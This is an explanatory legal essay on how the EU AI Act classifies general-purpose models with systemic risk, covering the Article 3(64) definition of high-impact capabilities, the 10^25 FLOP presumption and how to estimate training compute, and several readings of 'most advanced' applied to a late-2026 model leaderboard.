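# High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act: the legal test and the 10^25 FLOP presumption

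## What the AI Act asks of the most capable AI models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants, and the rules for a system depend on what people use it for. The Act bans a few uses, attaches strict requirements or labelling duties to some others, and leaves most alone. Chapter V instead regulates the models underneath those products, regardless of how they are later used, and places the heaviest duties on the most capable ones. The Act distinguishes these models by their "high-impact capabilities", which roughly means capabilities on a par with the best models in existence.

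### Models, systems and providers

A model is the part of an AI product that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts during training until the outputs are useful. The European Commission, citing the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles), notes that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A chatbot, for example, is an AI system that includes a language model to compose its answers.

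A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, are the typical example. The definition, in point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. Under this rule, as the Commission's *General FAQ* summarises it, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many operations. The rule has exceptions,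 since a model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be broad enough.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time, for example as a download, as a cloud service, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or inside a product. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies equally to providers inside and outside the Union, so an American or Chinese company that offers a model to European customers has the same obligations as a French one.

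Many companies adapt existing models to their own purposes, but this rarely makes them providers of a new model. The European Commission sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the new provider need only document its own changes and the data it added.

### Two tiers of duties

The first tier applies to all general-purpose models and consists mainly of paperwork. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must keep technical documentation of its model, including how the model was trained and tested, and give it to the authorities on request. The provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rights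 holders' opt-outs from data mining, and publish a summary of its training content using an official template. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The second tier applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the label the Act gives to models with high-impact capabilities. Their providers carry all the first-tier duties and four more, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

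- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and this includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether these come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
- They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, without undue delay.
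- They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

Unlike documentation, which describes a model the provider has already decided to release, the second-tier duties can affect the release itself, because a provider that finds a serious risk must address it. These duties also begin early, since the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for classification, or of learning that it will.

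Classification matters most to open-source developers. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, is exempt from both documentation duties and from appointing a representative, though it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, and the provider must then meet those duties as well as the additional ones for systemic-risk models.

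Article 51 determines which tier a model belongs in. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it by an individual decision. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can be compared on the same tasks. A model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, without any testing, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

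### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than a total. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

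No meter reads this number off directly, but a short formula comes close. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give it as

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or a piece of one.

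The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token and makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this takes about 2N operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change each parameter to make the prediction less wrong, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and multiplying by the number of tokens gives the total.

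A mixture-of-experts model, a common design, contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them to process each token. Only the parameters used for a given token are active, so only they count towards N. A model that activates a tenth of its trillion parameters for each token needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, shows the formula at work. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and the training data came to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

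6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula omits the compute a language model uses to compare the tokens of a text with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but around 5% of it used texts of 131,000. Including this compute gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. Erben and colleagues conclude that the simple formula is good enough in most cases. The difference has no legal consequence for Llama, because both figures are about four times the threshold, but it could put a model estimated at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the threshold.

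A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the duration of training and the share of that top speed they achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations a second. Chips that train language models typically run at between 20% and 60% of their maximum speed. At 40%, this cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days and reach Llama's total after about 67. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, but a provider knows its own inputs, most of them in advance. Once it has settled on the size of a model and the amount of data, it can work out before training starts whether it will cross the threshold, which is much of the appeal of compute as a legal trigger.

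### Timetable, enforcement and fines

The duties in both tiers, set out in Chapter V, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine providers for breaching them during the first year, because Article 101, on fines, applied only from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

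Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules. Its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists what this allows. The Commission can demand information and access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also make a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, which may be worse for a large developer than a fine. According to the notice, the Commission turns first to technical talks with providers.

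The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is greater, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the substantive rules, supplying misleading information and refusing access to the model.

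The AI Office does this work. It is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, and the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but not general-purpose models. Recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over these models.

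The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the Commission itself acknowledges. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider can interpret "high-impact capabilities" differently, but it may then have to defend its interpretation before the Court.

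### What the 2026 amendment left in place

Regulation 2026/1744, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the first substantial revision of the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's new powers took effect. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for AI in areas such as hiring and credit and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned readers not to mistake this for a general pause, because the provisions on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

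The Omnibus did not change Article 51. Its list of amendments skips from Article 50 to Article 56, so the articles on classification, notification and both tiers of duties are unchanged. It also kept the original definition of high-impact capabilities. Its only changes to the Act's list of definitions were to rewrite the entry on safety components and add two entries on company size. The European Commission's online edition of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages, and none are marked in Article 51. The Omnibus made only peripheral changes to the rules on general-purpose models. For instance, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act, and the AI Office gains wider authority over systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

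Article 51 still combines a test that changes over time with a fixed number. The test compares a model with the most advanced models, so it becomes harder to meet whenever a developer produces a better one. The number, 10^25, dates from the 2023 negotiations. Erben and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to five-fold every year between 2018 and 2024, a pace that multiplies compute by 64 to 125 in three years. Over the same period, developers kept finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. A model can now exceed 10^25 FLOP and be far from the frontier, and better methods could eventually let a model below the threshold reach a standard that once took far more compute. The legislators foresaw some of this, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The figure is still 10^25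 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

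## The legal definition, phrase by phrase

The main test for the upper tier is a one-line definition in the Act. Under Article 3(64), as the European Commission reproduces it, high-impact capabilities must "match or exceed the capabilities recorded" in whichever general-purpose models are the "most advanced". The definition names no model, gives no number and does not mention harm. Anyone applying it has to work from the expressions "capabilities", "match or exceed", "recorded" and "most advanced".

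### The wording of Article 3(64)

The Act does not define "capability". The word ordinarily means anything a model can do, even if nobody has yet used it that way. The closest defined term is "performance", which means an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The plural "capabilities" is also ambiguous. A model might write better code than any rival but be mediocre at translation, and the definition does not specify whether one outstanding skill is enough or whether the model must match the most advanced models in every skill.

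A model can "match or exceed" the most advanced models without leading the field. A new model that equals the strongest existing model has high-impact capabilities, and the existing model still has them too. The word "exceed" also implies that the comparison is with earlier models, since a model cannot exceed the most advanced models if it is already one of them.

The word "recorded" ties the standard to evidence, so a skill that nobody has tested for does not raise it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, or when deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) start to work with it. The standard for every other model can therefore rise without a new release, for example if testers give an existing frontier model better tools and it solves problems it could not solve before.

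The definition does not specify who must record the capabilities or whether the record must be public. This matters because many developers keep the details of their models secret. According to White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, providers must compare their models with other advanced models as far as they can get the information, and the Act does not address the fact that outsiders cannot fully assess a proprietary model. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that such a standard is always backward-looking, since it measures new models against the performance of old ones. The objection is reasonable for providers planning a model a year ahead, because they cannot know what the record will contain on the day of release.

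"Most advanced" covers more than one model, but the definition does not specify how many or on what date. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act refer to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission rejects a fixed level of capability and expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. The most advanced models are the reference set against which an evaluator compares a given model. Only general-purpose models can belong to it, so a specialised program does not set the standard even if it beats all of them at chess.

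### From capability to duties

Article 3(64) has no effect by itself. It matters because Article 51(1)(a) uses the term it defines, and the reasoning from there to the provider's duties is short:

1. A general-purpose model's capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the reference set.
2. The model therefore has high-impact capabilities (Article 3(64)).
3. The model therefore belongs to the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 51(1)(a)).
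4. Its provider therefore owes the additional duties in Article 55.

The third step takes effect without any decision by the authorities. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats the provider as bound as soon as the model meets the condition.

No step in this chain requires anyone to demonstrate a systemic risk, even though the class is named after it. The separate definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is demanding. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model into the products other companies build on it.

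Recital 111 links the two definitions. Its premise is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and its conclusion is that a model with high-impact capabilities should count as presenting such risks. The Act builds this generalisation about how AI causes harm into the classification so that regulators need not prove it for each model.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also exhibit systemic risk in the sense of Article 3(65). Otherwise, they point out, the Act would label a frontier model systemically risky even if near-perfect guardrails prevented it from doing harm.

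The wording of the Act fits this reading poorly. Article 51(1) classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", and high-impact capabilities are one of them. The possibility of a capable but harmless model appears only in Article 52(2), which allows a provider to argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider therefore has to make the case for taking its model out of the class. The European Commission also directly rejects the guardrail example. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of the provider's continuing duty to assess and mitigate it. A practical reason for this position is that users may find ways around a safeguard, and anyone who can download a model's parameters may be able to remove the safeguard.

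The premise about capability and risk appears in a recital, which limits its force. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) it added that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions. Recitals still help to interpret provisions whose wording is open. White & Case expect the Court to interpret unclear parts of the AI Act by their purpose, as it has done with other EU laws, and the legislators explained that purpose in the recitals.

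Recital 111 explains why capability leads to classification, which Article 51 does not. But the recital also suggests that a model should count as presenting systemic risk if its reach gives it a significant impact on the internal market. It is unreliable on this point, because Article 51 contains no such automatic rule and leaves widely used models to an individual Commission decision. A provider whose model is notable only for its large number of users can therefore rely on Article 51 to argue that the model is not classified automatically.

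### Generality, danger and risk

High-impact capabilities differ from significant generality, the breadth of ability that makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP of training compute. It generates text and has ten times the compute in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, yet it is not general-purpose, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Even if it transcribed speech better than any general-purpose model, and so exceeded the recorded standard at that task, it would still fall outside Chapter V. A modest chatbot that can summarise, translate and write simple programs is general enough for the first tier but falls far short of the second.

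ESM3, a model that generates proteins, is a harder case. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the Act ambiguous about biological models, but infers from Recital 110's mention of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the legislators did not have only human-language models in mind. It also finds that ESM3 meets many of the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk. This shows at most that a biological model could do the kind of harm the legislators feared, not that ESM3 can perform a wide range of distinct tasks or match the best general-purpose models. Such a model could more plausibly be classified as having systemic risk under Annex XIII, the list of criteria for individual Commission decisions. According to White & Case's summary, the list provides for separate state-of-the-art thresholds for different types of input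 and output, such as biological sequences.

Whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur produce a pathogen, does not depend on what other models can do. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists several such capabilities, including lowering the barriers to weapons development, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and self-replication, but none of them appears in Article 3(64).

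Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced models of its time, a dangerous model can fall outside it and a weak one can meet it. A general-purpose model that gives workable help with a pathogen would no longer have high-impact capabilities once it trailed the frontier by two years, even though it would be as dangerous as on the day of its release. If the Act had applied in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 would have had high-impact capabilities as one of the most advanced models of its day, although it struggled with two-digit multiplication.

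A model's danger becomes important after classification, when the provider has to decide what to test for. The July 2025 Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show compliance, specifies four systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues list them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Systemic risk differs from both because it depends on circumstances outside the model. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a provider first offers a frontier model only to fifty vetted laboratories, through a service it monitors, and later publishes the same model for anyone to download. The model's capabilities are high-impact in both cases, but misuse is much more likely in the second. Recital 110 describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well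 as its capabilities, and lists release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence it.

Article 3(65) nevertheless requires that a systemic risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read these words. If they refer to a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks, hardly any risk qualifies, since older models can assist with cyberattacks too. If they refer to any capability of the most advanced models, including ordinary text generation, almost every risk qualifies. Hacker and colleagues consider the third reading correct, though not ideal. It treats a risk as specific when its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Help with biological weapons, for example, would qualify if frontier models helped attackers substantially more than older models do.

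This reading fits the Act's definition of risk, which is a matter of degree, but it has the awkward result that a risk equally high in old and new models is not systemic, however high it is. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are also hard to call specific to the best models if they become rarer as models improve. In an early comparison that Hacker and colleagues cite, the rate fell from 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow way to include hallucinations, which is to argue that better models' errors are more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them.

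### What follows from a relative definition

The definition compares models with one another, so some model always satisfies it. The best general-purpose model matches the most advanced models because it is one of them. If scientists established that no current model could cause large-scale harm, the leading models would still have high-impact capabilities, and their providers would have to rely on the exception in Article 52(2). The definition can also leave out dangerous models. If fifty models could all help with a serious cyberattack, it would cover only those at or near the frontier. Hacker and colleagues point to image models behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others.

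A model can also stop meeting the definition without changing. Suppose a provider releases a model in January that equals the best on record, and four competitors release much stronger models in June. The January model then no longer matches the most advanced models. White & Case warn that a model that meets the test now might not meet it a month later. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem" and consider it perverse, because the model's risks and the contexts in which people use it have not changed.

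A provider's duties do not necessarily end as soon as competitors overtake its model. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider can cite being overtaken to argue for an exception, but the European Commission's position is that the provider stays bound until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments.

When progress slows, by contrast, weaker developers catch up with the frontier and more models match the best on record. Hacker and colleagues note that it then becomes unclear which of them count as the most advanced. The definition is therefore broadest when the field is changing least. Whether that breadth makes sense depends on how many of these models are dangerous.

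### Whether the definition is circular

Commentators who call the Act's definitions circular do not all mean the same thing. Article 3(65) is not circular, because it depends on Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison and never mentions risk. Lee and Chaudhry (2024), in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, remark that Article 3(65) appears circular at first glance because it explains the risk of these models as a risk specific to their high-impact capabilities.

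A model that matches the present standard already meets the definition of high-impact capabilities. Carey, who calls the definition "recursive", paraphrases it as capabilities higher than those of the present. This paraphrase leaves out the word "match" and would create a test that no current model could pass.

A better objection is that the definition is circular, because it compares a model with the most advanced models, and the model may be one of them. This circularity is a problem only if the evaluator needs the answer before starting. An evaluator can test all the models, rank them by their results and pick out the top ones without knowing the legal status of any. If the model in question ranks first, it trivially matches the standard, which is the right result.

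The circularity does become a problem if a model can "match" another while scoring slightly lower. The European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". Suppose that a model matches another if it scores within 10% of it, and that four models score 100, 91, 83 and 75. The second model needs 90 to match the first, so it qualifies. If it then joins the reference set, the third model needs only 81.9 and also qualifies. The fourth then needs only 74.7, so it counts as one of the most advanced models despite scoring 25% below the first.

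The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the reference set first and never using a model that merely matches it as the standard for the next. If the reference set contains only the leader, the second model qualifies and the other two do not. The definition therefore works if choosing the reference set and comparing models with it remain separate steps, but the Commission's equivalence tends to merge them.

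### The thresholds that paragraph 1 does not contain

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, when necessary, to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2". A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission amends or supplements the non-essential parts of a law, using powers granted by that law. The only threshold in the two paragraphs is the figure of 10^25 in paragraph 2. Paragraph 1 contains only the condition about high-impact capabilities and the Commission's power to classify models individually.

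This may be careless drafting, and the Commission's guidelines repeat the phrase without comment. Recital 111 suggests another explanation. It describes the compute figure as an "initial threshold" and says the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks and indicators of capability. It then refers to "thresholds" in the plural, along with tools and benchmarks for assessing high-impact capabilities, and adds that all of these should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The drafters seem to have assumed that the capability test would acquire cut-offs of its own, such as a minimum score on a benchmark. If so, they left paragraph 1(a) to be completed later, and it still has no cut-off in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026.

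Carey notes that the Commission cannot use a delegated act to change an essential element of a law, and the comparison with the most advanced models is a strong candidate for such an element because it determines who has the heaviest duties in Chapter V. The comparison is also part of Article 3, and the Commission's power under Article 51(3) covers only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators. The same paragraph requires the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", so the Commission could express the test as a benchmark score but would have to raise that score as models improved. Replacing the comparison with a fixed level of danger would probably require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

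## Which models count as the most advanced

Until the Commission sets such a score, anyone who applies Article 3(64) has to decide which models count as the most advanced. A larger group can bring more providers under the heavier duties because it includes weaker models, and a new model arguably needs to match only the weakest of them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) follows this logic. It proposes a cut-off between the weakest model in the most advanced group and the strongest model outside it, but does not specify where the group should end.

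### A ranking from November 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, publishes a ranking that shows how much depends on this choice. Its *Comparison of Models* lists the nine tests that make up its Intelligence Index. They cover office work, programming, physics problems and factual knowledge, among other things. The table gives selected places from the company's *LLM Leaderboard* in late November 2026. It omits the models in fifth to tenth place, which scored between 59 and 50.

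| Place | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| 11 | Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 50 |
| 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| 13 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| 14 | Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 43 |
| 16 | Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |
| 18 | Tencent Hy4 | Tencent | 35 |
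| 20 | GLM-5.3 | Z AI | 32 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese company, is the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The next three models in Artificial Analysis's open-weight ranking are also Chinese: Tencent Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33 points), and GLM-5.3.

### Five readings of "most advanced"

Under the narrowest reading, only the best model counts, which in this ranking is Claude Fable 5.2. This reading needs no arbitrary number, but it fits the Act poorly because Article 3(64) refers to "models" in the plural. The standard would also have moved to a different model five times in seven months. GPT-5.5 led the index in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, and Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead in August. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead in September,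 and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 led later in the autumn, before Fable 5.2 overtook them.

A second reading is that the most advanced models are the top N, such as the top ten. This fits the plural "models" and is easy to apply once someone has chosen N, but the Act does not give a number. A fixed N also ignores the gaps between models' scores. The top ten excludes Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Wonder, the top fifteen includes both, and the top twenty includes GLM-5.3, which has less than half of Fable's score. The evaluator must also decide what counts as one model. Many models have settings that use more or less computation per answer, and Artificial Analysis tests these settings separately. Two settings of Fable 5.2 have the two highest scores and a third comes just after GPT-6.2 Astra, so a top four that counted each setting separately would contain only two models.

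The third reading includes every model within some margin of the best. With a margin of 10%, the cut-off in November is 58.5 points and the set has five members, none from Meta. Including Kimi K3.1 Pro would take a margin of about 29%, and including Muse Wonder about 32%. Unlike a top ten, this set grows when scores are close together and shrinks when a few developers pull ahead. In April 2026, when GPT-5.5 led with 60 points, a 10% margin would have included two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which both scored 54. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) listed Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the "current frontier models", four points behind the leader. By November, the best Chinese open-weight model was 19 points behind.

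Part of that change may come from the index rather than the models, which is the main weakness of a margin. In early September, GLM-5.3 scored 60, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored six points above Sol, which suggests a gap of about seven points between Astra and GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis has since replaced several of its tests. On the new version, GLM-5.3 scores 32 and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists Astra at 57, a gap of 25 points. A rule such as "within ten points of the leader" would have included GLM-5.3 in September and excluded it in November because the tests changed.

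A fourth reading takes the best model from each leading developer, so one company cannot fill the set with several versions of its own product. If the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the set is Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Muse Wonder cannot belong to the set while Meta offers the stronger Muse Wonder Full. This reading requires a regulator to decide which developers are leading, which is difficult. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that Google's best model ranked only tenth on the index and that industry insiders doubted whether the company could catch up. A regulator listing the leading developers that week might have left Google out, shortly before one of its models reached the top.

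The fifth reading compares models separately for each modality, the kind of input or output a model handles, such as text, images or sound. A general-purpose model that produced the best video could then have high-impact capabilities even if it wrote poor code. Point (d) of Annex XIII gives some support to this reading by referring to "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality" (quoted from Prighter's *Annex XIII* page). The annex applies to designation, not the automatic test, but it uses the term that Article 3(64) defines, so the drafters probably expected more than one standard.

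The modality reading can make the upper tier very broad, since every modality has a leader, however modest its abilities. The index cannot show which models this reading would add, because Artificial Analysis reports its tests of visual and multilingual ability separately and leaves them out of the score, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Muse Wonder or a Chinese model could therefore lead in some modality despite its place in the table. A top language model may not be included in the comparison for some modalities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts images but produces only text.

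The next table applies the readings to the November scores. It also includes a version of the rule from Hobbhahn and colleagues that puts the cut-off at the widest gap in the upper part of the ranking. That gap is seven points, between Qwen4 Max and the models below it.

| Reading | Models in the set | Lowest score | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best model | 1 | 65 | No | No |
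| Best of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 3 | 61 | No | No |
| Within 10% of the best | 5 | 59 | No | No |
| Top 10 | 10 | 50 | No | No |
| Within 30% of the best | 12 | 46 | Yes | No |
| Above the widest gap | 14 | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Top 20 | 20 | 32 | Yes | Yes |

Only the top twenty includes Muse Ember, Tencent Hy4 and the other Chinese open-weight models. The widest-gap rule gives a clear cut-off here, but one new model scoring 40 would split the gap and could move the cut-off.

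A narrow margin below the leading model fits the wording of Article 3(64) best. It allows for several models, as the plural "models" requires, and excludes those far behind the leader, which few people would call "most advanced". But neither the definition nor the index gives a principled reason to set the margin at 10% rather than 15%.

### How many models or providers the experts had in mind

Two groups of experts who worked on the Act's implementation have suggested how many models or providers should be in the upper tier, which carries the heavier duties. The reference set of most advanced models may be smaller than this tier, because models outside the set can still match its capabilities.

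The independent chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited the legal requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and inferred that the duties concern a small group at the frontier. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from mid-2025. They also warned that the compute presumption could soon cover hundreds of models, far more than they had in mind when they wrote the chapter.

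The definition supports a small group but not these particular numbers. Fifteen providers would be a broad reading of "most advanced" in late 2026. Including fifteen developers from the November leaderboard would mean including models that score less than half as high as the leader. The lower end of the range is easier to defend, although it would still include companies other than the three that hold the top four places.

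Erben and colleagues recommend using the compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They count models rather than companies, so their range is compatible with the chairs' range if most providers have one or two models in the group. Their reasons are mainly practical. They expect a few well-funded organisations to keep developing most frontier models, which makes those organisations a natural focus for regulators. They also point out that regulators have limited staff and thorough evaluations take time and expertise, so a short list allows regulators to examine each model properly. If the threshold instead followed a fixed level of capability, it would have to fall as training became more efficient, and would then cover many older models.

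In their more detailed proposal, Erben and colleagues would have the regulator cover the top N models by training compute in each review period, choosing N after studying the market rather than fixing it at 10 to 20. They also consider setting the threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Both methods select models by training compute, so an inefficient model could be covered ahead of a more capable one.

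A regulator's capacity can sensibly guide enforcement priorities, but it is a weak basis for interpreting Article 3(64). The chairs recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. If N depended on capacity, hiring those people would make some models "most advanced" even though the models had not changed. Erben and colleagues avoid this problem because they are designing a threshold that the Commission can adjust, and do not claim to define the Act's terms. They also consider the purpose of the short list of new models, which gives regulators an early view of what AI will soon be able to do but does not cover every model that has already reached a worrying level.

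### Unreleased models

The best model on a public leaderboard may not be the best in existence. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than the ones they offer to the public. If these internal models counted among the most advanced, they would raise the level of capability that other models must match to be classed as high-impact.

The Act mostly excludes unreleased models from the set of advanced models used for comparison, because the exclusion of research models and prototypes in Article 3(63) also applies to that set. The capabilities of a model that exists only in a laboratory therefore do not count, even if the developer has measured them carefully. The argument for exclusion is weaker if the developer's employees already use the model for ordinary work, such as writing code for commercial products, because this goes beyond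 research and prototyping.

The word "recorded" does not settle whether an unreleased model can influence the standard. Testers often record what a model can do before the public can use it. Meta, for example, gave Artificial Analysis access to Muse Spark 1.2 before releasing it. Such a record could be complete and public while the model was still in development. A model needs a record to influence the standard, but the definition must also apply to the model.

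Some models fall between full release and purely internal use. Meta offered the strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 only in a limited release, but Artificial Analysis still scored it. A limited release to customers is still a release, so there is little reason to ignore the result. Claude Fable 5 led one of the main tests in June 2026 while it was "not currently available for use" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic had already released the model, so the exclusion for work "before" market placement no longer applied. Its capabilities had been on the public record since launch and remained there during the pause in availability.

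Including internal models would also have the perverse effect that a developer could avoid the capability test for its product by keeping a better model in the laboratory, although the compute presumption might still apply. Suppose that a developer has an internal model that scores 80 points on the index and sells one that scores 65. With a margin of 10%, the cut-off would be 72 points, and no model on sale would have high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues raise a related concern that, if thresholds follow the frontier, a leading laboratory could time its disclosures to shift the threshold in its favour without ever deploying the capabilities it disclosed.

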